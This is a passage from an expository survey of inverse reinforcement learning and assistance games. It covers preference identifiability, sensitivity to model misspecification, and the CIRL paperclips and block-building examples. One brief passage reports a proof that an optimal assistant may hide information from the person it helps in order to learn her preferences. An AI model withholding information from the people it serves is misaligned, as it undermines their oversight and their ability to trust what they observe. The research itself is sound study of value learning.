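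This evidence shows that the model's reasoning is somewhat like people's, but Alice and Beth are fictional, so nobody can check whether the inferred preferences are right. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard than human judgment is a priority for later work. Their model also needs a list of possible biases in advance. Chan, Critch and Dragan (*Human irrationality*, 2021) found in simulations that an observer who wrongly assumes Boltzmann rationality loses far more accuracy than one who faces a difficult bias but knows which it is.

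### Can an observer infer the biases too?

It would be convenient if an observer could work out people's biases and their preferences together, from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this is impossible without further assumptions. They describe a person as a pair: a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. Many pairs produce the same policy. For the woman who brews whenever there is no coffee, they include these:

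| Her planner | Her reward function |
|---|---|
| Chooses the best action | 1 for each minute with coffee |
| Chooses the worst action | −1 for each minute with coffee |
| Brews, whatever the reward function is | 0 everywhere |
| Chooses the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each press of the brew button |
| Chooses the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each press of the brew button |

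In fact, *any* reward function fits any policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces that policy.

This ambiguity is worse than the degeneracy that Ng and Russell found. Amin and Singh could reduce degeneracy by moving the walls of a maze and watching the person again. That doesn't help here, because someone who minimizes the reward function −R acts exactly like someone who maximizes R in every maze. More data can't help either, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows the person's complete policy.

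The ambiguity can lead to large losses. Applied to this problem, a theorem of Tom Everitt and colleagues shows that whatever policy a robot follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the worst regret possible. Suppose a robot doesn't know whether a woman loves coffee or hates it. Serving her coffee half the time halves the robot's greatest possible regret, and no policy can reduce it further.

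When explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Any such program can also produce the policy by running the planner on the reward function, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy. The indifferent planner with a reward of zero and the two button-pressing pairs each add only a few symbols to the policy, so all three are about as simple as any pair that fits can be.

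Occam's razor also fails to separate the true pair of planner and reward function from its opposite. A programmer can turn one into the other by replacing "maximise" with "minimise" in the planner and reversing the signs in the reward function, which makes the program hardly any longer.

The proofs leave some room for doubt. "Simple" depends on the programming language, and somebody could invent a language in which the true pair has a very short name. To exclude this, Armstrong and Mindermann consider only languages in which steps such as reversing a sign take little code. They also ignore small differences in length, although under a standard simplicity prior each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so a ten-bit difference would favour the shorter explanation by about a thousand to one.

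They also conjecture, but have not proved, that the true pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones, in which case choosing the simplest pair would rule it out. Their main argument is that a true description of a person must include the size of every bias in every situation. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, so the description must include many choices that can't be determined from the policy. If the conjecture is false, the true pair would be about as simple as the others, so simplicity still couldn't be used to identify it.

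Armstrong and Mindermann see "no reason for despair". People judge one another's preferences and mistakes every day and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that don't come from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and suggest that a few of them, with enough data, might make it possible to infer people's preferences.

In the kitchen example, two assumptions are enough to rule out the absurd explanations. If the woman does better by her own reward function than she would by acting at random, she can't be indifferent or be choosing the worst actions. If her rewards depend on whether there is coffee and not on which button she presses, the button-pressing explanation is ruled out too. But the smoker violates the first assumption, because whenever a cigarette is available, they do worse by their own values than they would by acting at random. An observer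 who relied on that assumption would infer the opposite of the smoker's true preference. Modest assumptions can therefore exclude a true explanation along with the absurd ones, and nobody has proved that any short list of assumptions works for people in general.

Knowing how a person reasons could also help an observer infer their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, also named Alice, who holds a strong hand and calls a bet by Bob. She may want to win and expect to, judging by her cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and expect him to win because he is playing confidently. These opposite goals lead to the same call. Someone who could read her reasoning as a computer program might see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. The observer would still need to know what the parts of the program represent, which is much harder to work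 out for a brain.

### How wrong can the behavioural model be?

In practice, observers assume a behavioural model. The model will always be somewhat wrong, so the important question is how much harm its errors do. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science and psychology.

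They set out the basic framework a year earlier. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write f for the model that the observer assumes and g for the rule that the person really follows. If the true reward function is R\*, the person's policy is g(R\*). With unlimited data, the observer finds a reward function R_h that explains this policy under the assumed model:

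f(R_h) = g(R\*).

The model f is robust to g if every such R_h is equivalent to R\*. Equivalence can mean that the two have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order. The stricter standard matters if the best policy later becomes impossible and a robot has to find the next best.

By either standard, the exact-optimality model tolerates no error. An observer who uses this model assumes that the actions a person chooses are exactly the optimal ones, so any mistake leads the observer to infer a reward function with the wrong optimal policies, as it did for the woman who once left B by accident. Even a perfect demonstrator doesn't reveal the full ranking, because her choices show only which actions are best.

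An observer who assumes the Boltzmann model recovers the correct optimal policies if, in every state, the person takes each action at least sometimes and the best action most often. The observer infers that more frequent actions are more valuable, and therefore always ranks the most frequent action highest, however the person distributes the remaining choices.

Suppose the three places from earlier have true rewards of 0 for A, 1 for B and 0.5 for C, and that a woman, wherever she is, goes to B 40% of the time, to A 35% and to C 25%. An observer with γ = 0.8 and β = 1 correctly infers that B is the best place, but estimates that A's reward is 0.17 below B's and C's is 0.59 below B's, when the true differences are 1 and 0.5. If the road to B closes, a robot using these estimates will take her to A, which she likes least.

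Skalse and Abate prove that an observer who uses the Boltzmann model gets the full ranking right only if the person is Boltzmann-rational and the observer is wrong about nothing except β. An error in β only rescales the rewards. Cao and colleagues use a model in which a person gets a bonus for keeping her choices varied. With that model, the observer gets the full ranking right only if he is wrong about nothing except the size of the bonus.

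The condition for getting the best policies right has to hold in every state, which makes it stricter than it sounds. Someone who chooses well in 99 situations but usually gives in to temptation in the hundredth doesn't satisfy it. Alice at the door of the donut shop doesn't satisfy it either, if the observer wants to know which meal is better for her overall. A sensible person can also fail to satisfy it, like the woman who waits because she expects the robot to make the coffee.

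### A small error in the discount factor

The theorems above require the observer to know the discount factor and the transition probabilities exactly. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that small errors in these do not always lead to similar rankings of policies. Skalse and Abate had presumed in 2023 that they would.

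The error in an inferred reward function is measured by comparing it with the true one. Differences that can't affect the ranking of policies are removed, both functions are scaled to the same length, and the error is half the distance between them. The error is 0 if the two functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. A value near 0.5, which is typical for reward functions chosen at random, means the two are almost unrelated. The theorem shows that if the observer assumes a discount factor that is even slightly wrong, the model cannot guarantee an error below 0.5.

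One of their examples shows why. A traveller can go straight to her destination or stop at a halfway house first. Suppose that going straight gives a reward of 1 and the other route gives nothing. Now add something like a loan to the second route: she receives 160 on the way to the halfway house and pays back 200 on the next step. If her discount factor is 0.80, the loan is worth

160 − 0.80 × 200 = 0,

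so she behaves in the same way with or without it. If her discount factor is 0.79, the loan is worth

160 − 0.79 × 200 = 2,

which is more than she gets for going straight.

Suppose there is no loan, her true discount factor is 0.79 and the observer thinks it is 0.80. She usually goes straight. A reward function with the loan explains this as well as one without it, so the observer may choose the one with the loan. A robot that plans for her with that reward function and the correct discount factor will take her to the halfway house. Halving the observer's error doesn't remove the problem, because a loan twice as large has the same effect. Limiting all rewards to between −10 and 10 would rule out this loan, but a loan of 8 with a repayment of 10 would have the same effect if she gained only 0.01 by going straight.

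Errors in the transition probabilities cause a similar problem, with bets in place of loans. Suppose the observer thinks that the coffee machine works 75% of the time. The woman's reward function could include a bet that gains her 100 whenever the machine works and loses her 300 whenever it fails. By the observer's estimate the bet is fair, so it adds nothing to the value of brewing. If the machine really works 74% of the time, the bet is worth 74 − 78 = −4, which could outweigh her liking for coffee. Again, even a small error is enough, because the bet can be as large as necessary.

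Skalse and Abate also consider a small error in the observed behaviour. If the woman gets 0.01 for each minute with coffee and β is 1, she brews 50.2% of the time. If she gets −0.01, she brews 49.3% of the time. An error of one percentage point can therefore make her liking for coffee look like a dislike. The paper proves that no model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the rewards can avoid this. A robot that is wrong about such a weak preference does little harm, but the same mistake can happen with large rewards if most of them cancel out, as in the loan.

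These are worst-case results. A single pair of reward functions can break a guarantee, even if the model would work for nearly all the others, and few people have preferences that resemble a loan of 160. Skalse and Abate say that restricting the possible reward functions may avoid some of the negative results. For instance, if only one transition can have a reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are best. With any such restriction, the observer must be sure that the true reward function is among those allowed. Skalse and Abate also suggest replacing the worst case with a probability of being nearly right, and leave open whether similar theorems hold for hyperbolic discounting.

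### When errors stay bounded

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion under stronger conditions, though they also start with a negative result. For any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, they construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, yet the observer's estimate of that person's reward function has a squared error more than half the largest possible. This happens even though each recorded action is the person's most likely one. The constructed person is unusually fond of exactly the actions that happen to be in the data, a bias that real people are unlikely to have.

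To exclude cases like this, Hong and colleagues assume that behaviour responds steadily to the reward. Roughly, if making chocolate more rewarding leads someone to choose it over vanilla, making it more rewarding still never sends them back to vanilla. The technical condition is strong log-concavity, and a number c measures how sharply the probabilities respond. If θ\* stands for the true reward parameters and θ̃ for the inferred ones, then

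average of ‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) × average divergence,

where the divergence is a standard measure (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) of how far the person's choice probabilities are from the model's. As the behavioural model improves, the limit on the error shrinks towards zero.

Suppose a person chooses between two options whose values differ by 1, and the observer knows only that the difference is between −2 and 2. With β = 1, the observer's model predicts that someone with this preference chooses the better option 73% of the time. The person is slightly noisier and chooses it 65% of the time. The divergence is then about 0.016 and c is about 0.067, so the theorem limits the error to 0.69. The observer infers a difference of 0.62, so the actual error is 0.38. If the difference could be anywhere between −5 and 5, the limit would rise to 2.2, because people with strong preferences almost always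 choose the same option and their choices reveal little about how strong the preference is.

Hong and colleagues also derive limits on the divergence for two common biases. If the observer is wrong about the person's discount factor or about how the person thinks the world works, the divergence grows at most in proportion to the error. The limits are loose. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and an assumed discount factor of 0.80 when the true one is 0.79, the formula allows a divergence of 1.9, over a hundred times the divergence in the example above.

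This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's theorem about the discount factor because the two results start from different assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward function can explain the data best, which rules out the loan example. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption is false in most real problems, and that log-concavity is hard to interpret or check. They also object to measuring error by the distance between parameters, since two tiny rewards with opposite signs are very close together but make opposite behaviour optimal. Hong and colleagues give a navigation example in which log-concavity fails, and warn that anyone who relies on their limit in such a case could make catastrophic errors without knowing it.

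Experiments by Hong and colleagues support the hopeful view in simple settings. In a grid with simulated biases and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, small errors in the behavioural model led to small errors in the inferred reward. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer who assumes they play near-optimally will infer the wrong position for the landing pad. Hong and colleagues then trained a program to imitate the players. As they mixed more of its behaviour into the observer's model, the error in the pad's inferred position fell steadily.

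In each of these tests, the observer had to infer a single number, such as the position of the landing pad, so cases like loans or bets could not arise. The results are good evidence that an observer who already knows nearly everything about the reward can cope with a slightly wrong model of the person, but they are little evidence about an observer who must infer what somebody wants from life.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) replaces log-concavity with an assumption about the demonstrator, that some reward function close to the true one explains her behaviour in every environment. This describes someone who is slightly mistaken about the aim of a task. The paper proves that the inferred reward function then works about as well in new environments as the demonstrator does, apart from the usual error due to limited data. The theory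 doesn't cover a demonstrator who always makes the same choice in the same state, since it uses the variation in her choices to identify her rewards. It also doesn't cover Alice, who eats a donut when the shop is on her way and goes to the café when it isn't, because no single reward function close to her own explains both choices.

### Several poor demonstrators with known gaps

In May 2026, Kim and colleagues presented a method that avoids choosing a behavioural model by setting a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal behaviour. They prove three main results about the set of reward functions that meet every limit.

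A new demonstrator is certain to shrink the set if her limit is small enough compared with the time she spends on actions that nobody has shown before. The exact condition is

limit < (share of her time on new state–action pairs) ÷ (number of pairs already seen),

with the rewards scaled so that they add up to 1. This is very strict. If the earlier demonstrators have covered 400 pairs, even someone who does nothing but new things needs a limit below 0.0025. Kim and colleagues' grid experiment used a limit of 0.1 for everybody, so it can't have met the condition. The set may still have shrunk, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

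They also bound the error of any reward function in the set, measured by how far the truly optimal policy falls short of the best policy under that function. This error is small if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and their limits are small.

The third result applies even when nobody is close to optimal. It requires that, for every seriously wrong reward function, at least one demonstrator's limit is tight enough to rule it out. It isn't enough for the demonstrators to make different mistakes. Suppose a task consists of two equally important choices, and one demonstrator gets only the first right while the other gets only the second right. Each earns half of the possible reward, and each would still earn half if the reward function were reversed so that the wrong choices became the right ones. The true reward function and its opposite therefore both stay in the set,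 much as in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

Kim and colleagues also compare their method with standard methods that assume noisy optimality or use a ranking of the demonstrators. They construct data for which the possible error of their method is as small as one likes, while the error of the standard methods stays above a fixed amount. This proves that the standard methods can fail in this way, but not that they usually do.

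Their test results are better than one would expect from the proofs alone. Besides the grid test with demonstrators who each knew one shortcut, they ran a version in which the first demonstrator knew one shortcut, the second two, and so on up to all 20. Their method's error fell from 0.428 with one demonstrator to 0.002 with all of them, while the noisy-optimality method's error fell only from 0.594 to 0.330, although the last demonstrator was optimal.

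These figures describe one reward function from the set, while the theorems concern the worst one. Kim and colleagues choose the function they report by maximising the difference between the demonstrators' average reward and that of a baseline policy that they assume is much worse. The observer therefore needs to know of some clearly bad behaviour, as well as how far each demonstrator falls short. The demonstrators were also programs whose only fault was a lack of information about a shortcut or a tool.

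The stated limits are the main obstacle to using the method with people. When Alice eats a donut, she gives up 8 of the 10 units of reward she could have had at the café. An observer who thinks she is nearly optimal and sets a limit of 1 will discard her true preference. A limit of 8 keeps it, but also keeps reward functions under which she prefers donuts.

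## The proof that expert behaviour is not the best way to teach a partner

When Alice eats a donut or a player crashes in Lunar Lander, the person falls short by their own standards. But someone working with a robot may act differently than she would alone because doing so helps them both. This isn't an error, so a better model of human error doesn't correct for it.

A person demonstrating a task may be trying to teach it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that making coffee efficiently is an inefficient way to teach a robot to make it. The robot would learn more if the person also showed it which cupboard holds the spare coffee and what to do when someone leaves the pot on the hot plate. An observer who assumes she acts near-optimally must treat her trip to the cupboard as noise or as something she enjoys.

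The woman in the kitchen may be leaving work to the robot. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft. When it built some walls too high, the player broke one of the extra blocks, and the program inferred the right height and broke the others. Someone working alone would have had to break them all. An observer who ignored the program would take the blocks the player left standing as evidence that the player wanted them there. Likewise, if the woman leaves the brewing to the robot for three mornings, the Bayesian robot from earlier will be 85% sure that she dislikes coffee.

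She may also be allowing for the robot's mistakes. Suppose a full cup of coffee is worth 10 to her and a half-full cup 6. The robot that carries the cups spills half of the full ones and a tenth of the half-full ones. A full cup is then worth 5 on average and a half-full cup 5.4, so she pours half-full cups. An observer who ignores the spills will conclude that she prefers half-full cups to full ones.

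Allowing for a partner's mistakes also undermines the method of checking behaviour state by state. Ng and Russell's condition relies on some policy being best from every starting state, which is always true for a person acting alone. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* proves that there may be no such policy when one partner fixes a policy and the other responds with Boltzmann noise, so the best policy can depend on the starting state. In the paper, the machine plans around its partner's errors, but a person can do the same.

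### One reward function and two players

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) to describe such situations. A CIRL game, also called an assistance game, has a human and a robot who share one reward function, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). It depends on the state s, the human's action a_H, the robot's action a_R and a parameter θ that stands for what the human wants. The game goes as follows:

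1. Chance picks a starting state and a value of θ. Both players know the probabilities, but only the human sees θ.
2. Both players see the current state and choose their actions.
3. Both earn the same reward and see what the other did. The state changes with known probabilities, and they return to step 2.

A solution is a pair of policies, one for the human and one for the robot, that earns the highest expected total of discounted rewards. The human teaches and the robot learns only if doing so increases that total, because the definition doesn't require either.

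Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of policies in a CIRL game reduces to a planning problem with a single decision-maker, even though each player's best action depends on what the other will infer from it. For general problems with two players who know different things, the computing time can grow doubly exponentially. The single decision-maker is an imaginary coordinator who sees everything except θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule that assigns an action to every possible θ, such as "make bread if you want a sandwich and tomatoes if you want soup". The human applies the rule to her own θ, and the coordinator learns something about θ from what she does.

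The coordinator faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a Markov decision process in which the decision-maker can't see part of the state. The hidden part is θ, so the number of states is the number of world states times the number of possible values of θ.

The robot therefore only needs to keep track of the current state and its belief about θ, meaning the probability it gives to each value. If two histories lead to the same state and the same belief, every plan for the two players has the same expected reward after either history, so the robot doesn't need to remember which one occurred. But to calculate its belief from her actions, the robot has to assume a policy for her, because the same action can be evidence for different values of θ under different policies.

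The reduced problem can still be very large. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) consider a cooking game in which each player can add one of three ingredients or nothing. With two recipes, the coordinator has 4² × 4 = 64 options at each step, and with ten it has about 4 million. Malik and colleagues avoid this growth by relying on the human knowing everything relevant. Once the robot has a plan for responding to each of her actions, a program can work out her best action for every θ directly, so it only has to search through the robot's four actions.

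### IRL as the best reply to an expert

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe apprenticeship learning as a game with two phases so that they can compare CIRL with ordinary IRL. In the learning phase, the human and the robot take turns acting, although in the paper's examples the robot only watches. In the deployment phase, the robot acts alone.

In demonstration by expert, the human earns as much reward as she can on her own turn and ignores what the robot will learn from it. If the robot knows that she behaves this way, its best reply is to infer θ by IRL and then maximise the reward for the average θ in its belief. The second step follows from Ramachandran and Amir's result about the average reward function. The best reply to a noisy expert is the same, with Bayesian or maximum-entropy IRL.

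The next question is whether the human should go on acting this way once the robot uses IRL. Write π_E for the expert's policy and br(π) for a player's best reply to the policy π. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that there are games in which

br(br(π_E)) ≠ π_E.

In such a game, the human does better by not being the expert that the robot assumes.

### Paperclips and staples

They prove this with an example in which a human makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each, and a robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

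An expert makes two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above. She makes one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5. The robot infers θ accordingly:

| The human makes | The robot infers | Average θ | The robot's best output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | θ is below 0.5 | 0.25 | 90 staples, worth 67.5 (50 of each would be worth 50) |
| One of each | θ is 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 of each, worth 50 (90 of one kind would be worth 45) |
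| Two paperclips | θ is above 0.5 | 0.75 | 90 paperclips, worth 67.5 |

Now suppose that θ is 0.49, so she likes staples very slightly more than paperclips.

| The human makes | Her items are worth | The robot's items are worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 × 0.51 = 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50.00 | 51.00 |
| Two paperclips | 0.98 | 90 × 0.49 = 44.10 | 45.08 |

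The expert makes two staples, and the robot wrongly infers that she clearly prefers staples. Making one paperclip and one staple instead lowers her immediate reward by 0.02 but raises the total reward by 4.08.

If she makes two staples, the total is 2(1 − θ) + 90(1 − θ), or 92(1 − θ). If she makes one of each, it is always 51, because a paperclip and a staple together are worth 1. The two totals are equal when

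92(1 − θ) = 51,

which gives θ = 41/92, or about 0.446. By the same argument, one of each beats two paperclips when θ is below 51/92, or about 0.554. Her best reply to the robot is therefore to make one of each whenever θ lies between these limits.

The robot has no reason to change its policy in response. When it sees one of each, θ is now between 0.446 and 0.554 instead of exactly 0.5, but the average is still 0.5. When it sees two staples, the average θ falls from 0.25 to 0.22, so making 90 staples is still best. Neither player can gain by changing policy alone.

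A robot that still believes it is watching an expert will act correctly here, but it will be certain that θ is 0.5 when θ could be 0.45. This could matter later if the robot had to decide whether to ask her which item she prefers.

Assuming a noisy expert doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the robot uses the Boltzmann model with β = 1, applied to the value of the two items she makes. After seeing her make two staples, it estimates θ at about 0.35 on average and still makes 90 staples. After seeing her make one of each, it still makes 50 of each. The robot responds as it did before, so her best policy is also unchanged.

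### How large the loss can be

Expert behaviour loses very little on average in this game. An expert and an IRL robot earn 92 times the larger of θ and 1 − θ, which averages 69.00. The gain from teaching is 5 when θ is 0.5 and falls steadily to zero at both ends of the interval, so it averages 2.5 within it. The interval contains 11% of the possible values of θ. Teaching therefore raises the overall average by about 0.27, or 0.4%, to 69.27. Even a robot that knew θ from the start would raise it only to 69.28.

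The theorem shows that expert behaviour is not the best way to teach in some games, but it doesn't show that the loss is usually large. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found that teaching helped in a simulated navigation task. They predict that experienced users of apprenticeship learning systems will choose demonstrations that help the robot learn quickly.

The loss can be much larger in other games. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot who build a shape out of four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The person adds the third, and the robot sees this and adds the fourth. The goal is either a wide shape, which needs two more blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1.

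Someone working alone on the wide shape has to put her next block at the side. For the tall shape she could start with either block, so an IRL robot assumes that she picks one at random. Let b be the probability that the robot gives to the wide shape beforehand. After it sees a block at the side, this becomes

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b/(1 + b).

If b is 0.2, the result is only 1/3. The robot still assigns the tall shape a higher probability, so it puts its block on top. If she wants the wide shape, the pair earns 1 − 1 = 0. If she starts on top instead, the robot assigns the tall shape a probability of 1 and puts its block at the side, and they also earn 0. Nothing she can do will earn the possible 2. The same happens whenever b is below 1/3. Assuming she is more rational doesn't help the robot, because a block at the side is optimal for both shapes.

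With b = 0.2, the pair earns 0 a fifth of the time and 2 otherwise. The average is 1.6, or 20% below the best possible. As b approaches 1/3, the loss approaches a third.

Better reasoning by both players removes this loss. Suppose the person knows that the robot uses IRL and sometimes errs, following the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. These are her average earnings when b is 0.2:

| Her first block | If she wants the wide shape | If she wants the tall shape |
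|---|---|---|
| At the side | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| On top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

She should start at the side for the wide shape and on top for the tall one. Starting on top makes it clear to the robot that she wants the tall shape, so it makes fewer mistakes. A robot that expects her to reason like this can tell which shape she wants from a single block, and the pair always earns 2.

Lazarski and Fisac prove a general version of this result. They start with a robot that uses IRL, work out the person's best reply, and then the robot's best reply to that. The resulting pair of policies is optimal if the person's actions for different goals never overlap and signalling doesn't reduce the reward. The proof shows that, under these conditions, the pair does as well as it would if the robot already knew the goal, which no pair of policies can beat. The paperclips game narrowly fails the second condition,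 because at θ = 0.49 signalling reduces the reward by 0.02.

In the block game, every action a signalling person takes would also be optimal if she were working alone. The IRL robot wrongly assumes that she chooses at random between equally good actions. Collaboration can therefore make IRL fail even when the demonstrator is optimal at the task.

### Without an agreed code

One objection to the CIRL model is that a person and a robot can't agree on their policies in advance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this, and say that programming both players to follow a jointly planned pair of policies is clearly infeasible. Their optimal pair of policies is the best that the two could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned θ.

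Coordination matters because a game can have several optimal pairs. Suppose a woman puts out a red or blue cup to show whether she wants tea or coffee. Red could mean tea and blue coffee, or the reverse, and both codes work equally well. If she uses one code and the robot uses the other, it will always bring the wrong drink.

Some optimal codes are also too strange for people to use. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) study games in which neither player sees everything. They prove that an optimal assistant must sometimes take an action that hides information from the person, because she can learn something more important from its choice of action. She would have to treat a thermometer reading, for example, as a possible message from the assistant, when most people would assume it showed the temperature.

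*Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) gives simpler reasons why people depart from the best joint plan, even at the first step. They may want something slightly different, not know that the robot shares their goal, or plan imperfectly.

This objection is serious for the optimal pair, but not for the argument against demonstration by expert. At θ = 0.49, the woman only needs to know how the robot responds to each of her three choices to see that one of each is better, so they need no agreement. Lazarski and Fisac's procedure also needs no agreement, but both players have to start from the same idea of what someone would do alone.

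Players can also learn to coordinate through practice. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game that repeats for T rounds. In each round, the human finds out what she wants in that round and acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both see the reward. The paper gives a learning method for each player that together guarantee at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the total reward earned by the best fixed pair of policies, minus a shortfall that grows no faster than about T^(3/4).

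The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks slowly as they play, and halving the bound on it takes 16 times as many rounds. If they agree beforehand on a code that lets the human announce a new policy through a string of actions, halving the bound takes only about four times as many. Nobody knows whether they could learn this fast without the code.

The methods work because of diminishing returns. An assistant's policy is a list of responses, one for each human action, and each useful response adds less when the list already contains other good ones. This lets a program find a good policy without trying every possible policy. The human rarely changes her policy, and the assistant adapts quickly when she does.

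The guarantee is still weak. In the paperclips game, plain demonstration earns 99.6% of what a fully informed robot would, so a 63% guarantee is no reason to abandon demonstration. No efficient method can guarantee a higher percentage in every game unless RP = NP, which would make a large class of apparently hard problems easy. The human's method is also demanding, because she has to keep calculating a joint plan for herself and the assistant.

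### What the person has to know

CIRL also assumes that the human knows θ and reasons correctly about the robot. Someone who is still finding out what she likes does not know θ. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let the human's preferences change from round to round, but still assume that she knows her current ones.

In the paperclips game, at least, a small mistake about θ does little harm. If θ is 0.44 and she makes one of each because she thinks it is 0.45, the total is 51 instead of 51.52. Near the ends of the interval, the two choices are almost equally good.

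The human doesn't have to reason perfectly either. Malik and colleagues allow her to be Boltzmann-rational, provided that her Q-values include the robot's response to each action. At θ = 0.49, these Q-values are the table's totals of 46.92, 51.00 and 45.08. With β = 1, she makes one of each 98% of the time, compared with 33% if the Q-values included only her own two items. A model can therefore keep the usual assumption of noisy optimality and drop only the premise that she acts in isolation.

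Laidlaw and colleagues' approach, by contrast, doesn't require people to reason about the robot. They fix a model of how people behave and compute the assistant's best response to it. The model can come from recordings of people, and the method works in a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. But how well the assistant helps depends on how accurate the model is. The model also predicts each action from the current state and the goal, not from how the assistant has behaved, so it can't represent someone who gradually learns what she can leave to the assistant.

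### The effort of teaching

Osa and colleagues object that people could find it easier to demonstrate a task near-optimally than to teach it optimally, because a teacher also has to think about how the robot learns. Liu, Hamrick and colleagues (2018) similarly say in *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* that people are often unable or unwilling to make the mental effort to communicate their intentions explicitly.

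The reward function can include this effort. In the paperclips game, teaching adds 0.27 to the reward on average. If the effort of working out the best policy reduces the reward by more than that every time she plays, plain demonstration is better. If she already knows the policy and only signalling reduces the reward, by 1 unit for example, she should still signal when θ is between 42/92 and 50/92. If signalling reduces the reward by more than 5 units, she should never signal.

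She could also tell the robot what she wants. CIRL allows this, since speaking can be one of her actions, but Malik and colleagues rule it out in their cooking game because people often find it hard to specify their goals. Emmons and colleagues show that if a person considers only immediate rewards and can't tell the assistant her preferences, the best assistant may have to hide information from her to learn them. It no longer has this reason to hide information if she can tell it what she prefers.

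If some people teach and others don't, the robot can go wrong by assuming either. In the block game with b = 0.2, the pair's average earnings are:

| | She acts as if alone | She signals |
|---|---|---|
| The robot uses IRL | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| The robot expects signals | 1.2 | 2.0 |

A robot that expects signals does worse with someone who acts as if she were alone, because she starts the tall shape at the side half the time and the robot takes this as a request for the wide one. Lazarski and Fisac argue that such a robot is still preferable because it gives her more control. Whatever the robot believed beforehand, she can get either shape by choosing the right first block, whereas the IRL robot will never build the wide one with her. If average earnings were all that mattered, the robot in this example should expect signals only if more than half of the people it works with send them.

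## Simulations of people and robots working together

The human in the paperclips game has only three options, so she can compare their totals one by one. Someone steering a robot across a map has too many routes to do this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave a rule that approximates a good teaching route, and used it to test whether teaching still works better than expert demonstration in a larger task.

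### Teaching a robot where to go

In the simulation, the human steers the robot around a grid for the first half of the game. The robot then starts again from a random square and acts alone. The reward for each square is a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features, each of which is strongest at a known point on the map and fades with distance. The robot doesn't know the weights θ, which can be positive or negative, and infers them by maximum-entropy IRL.

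Because maximum-entropy IRL matches feature counts, the human can teach by choosing a route whose counts are close to those the robot expects from someone with her weights. Write φ(τ) for the counts on a route τ, and φ_θ for the counts the robot expects. The rule picks the route that maximises

θ·φ(τ) − η ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

The first term is the reward she earns along the way, and the second is a penalty for misleading the robot. The number η sets how much reward she will give up to teach, and when η = 0 she is an ordinary expert.

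Suppose that only two places matter, A is worth 1 a minute and B is worth 0.8, and a person has ten minutes to divide between them. An expert spends all ten in A. But the robot expects some noise. If it applies the Boltzmann formula to each minute with β = 2, it expects someone with her preferences to spend about six minutes in A and four in B. If she follows the rule with η = 0.05, she spends seven in A and three in B, and the robot infers that A is better by 0.42 a minute, when the true difference is 0.2. If the robot watched the expert instead, it would infer the largest difference it considers possible. If it later started next to B, it might then cross the whole map to reach A.

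In one example, the simulated expert went straight to the area with the highest reward and stayed there, and the robot learned where that area was but little else. The instructive demonstrator visited both areas of high reward.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared the two kinds of demonstration on 500 random sets of weights. They measured the robot's regret, the distance between the true and inferred rewards, and the difference between the routes that the maximum-entropy model predicts from each. Instructive demonstrations did better on all three measures (p < 0.0001). On the last two, the advantage was larger with 3 features than with 10, probably because fewer weights are easier to teach. The measures were only loosely related, so a more accurate estimate of the rewards did not always make the robot more useful.

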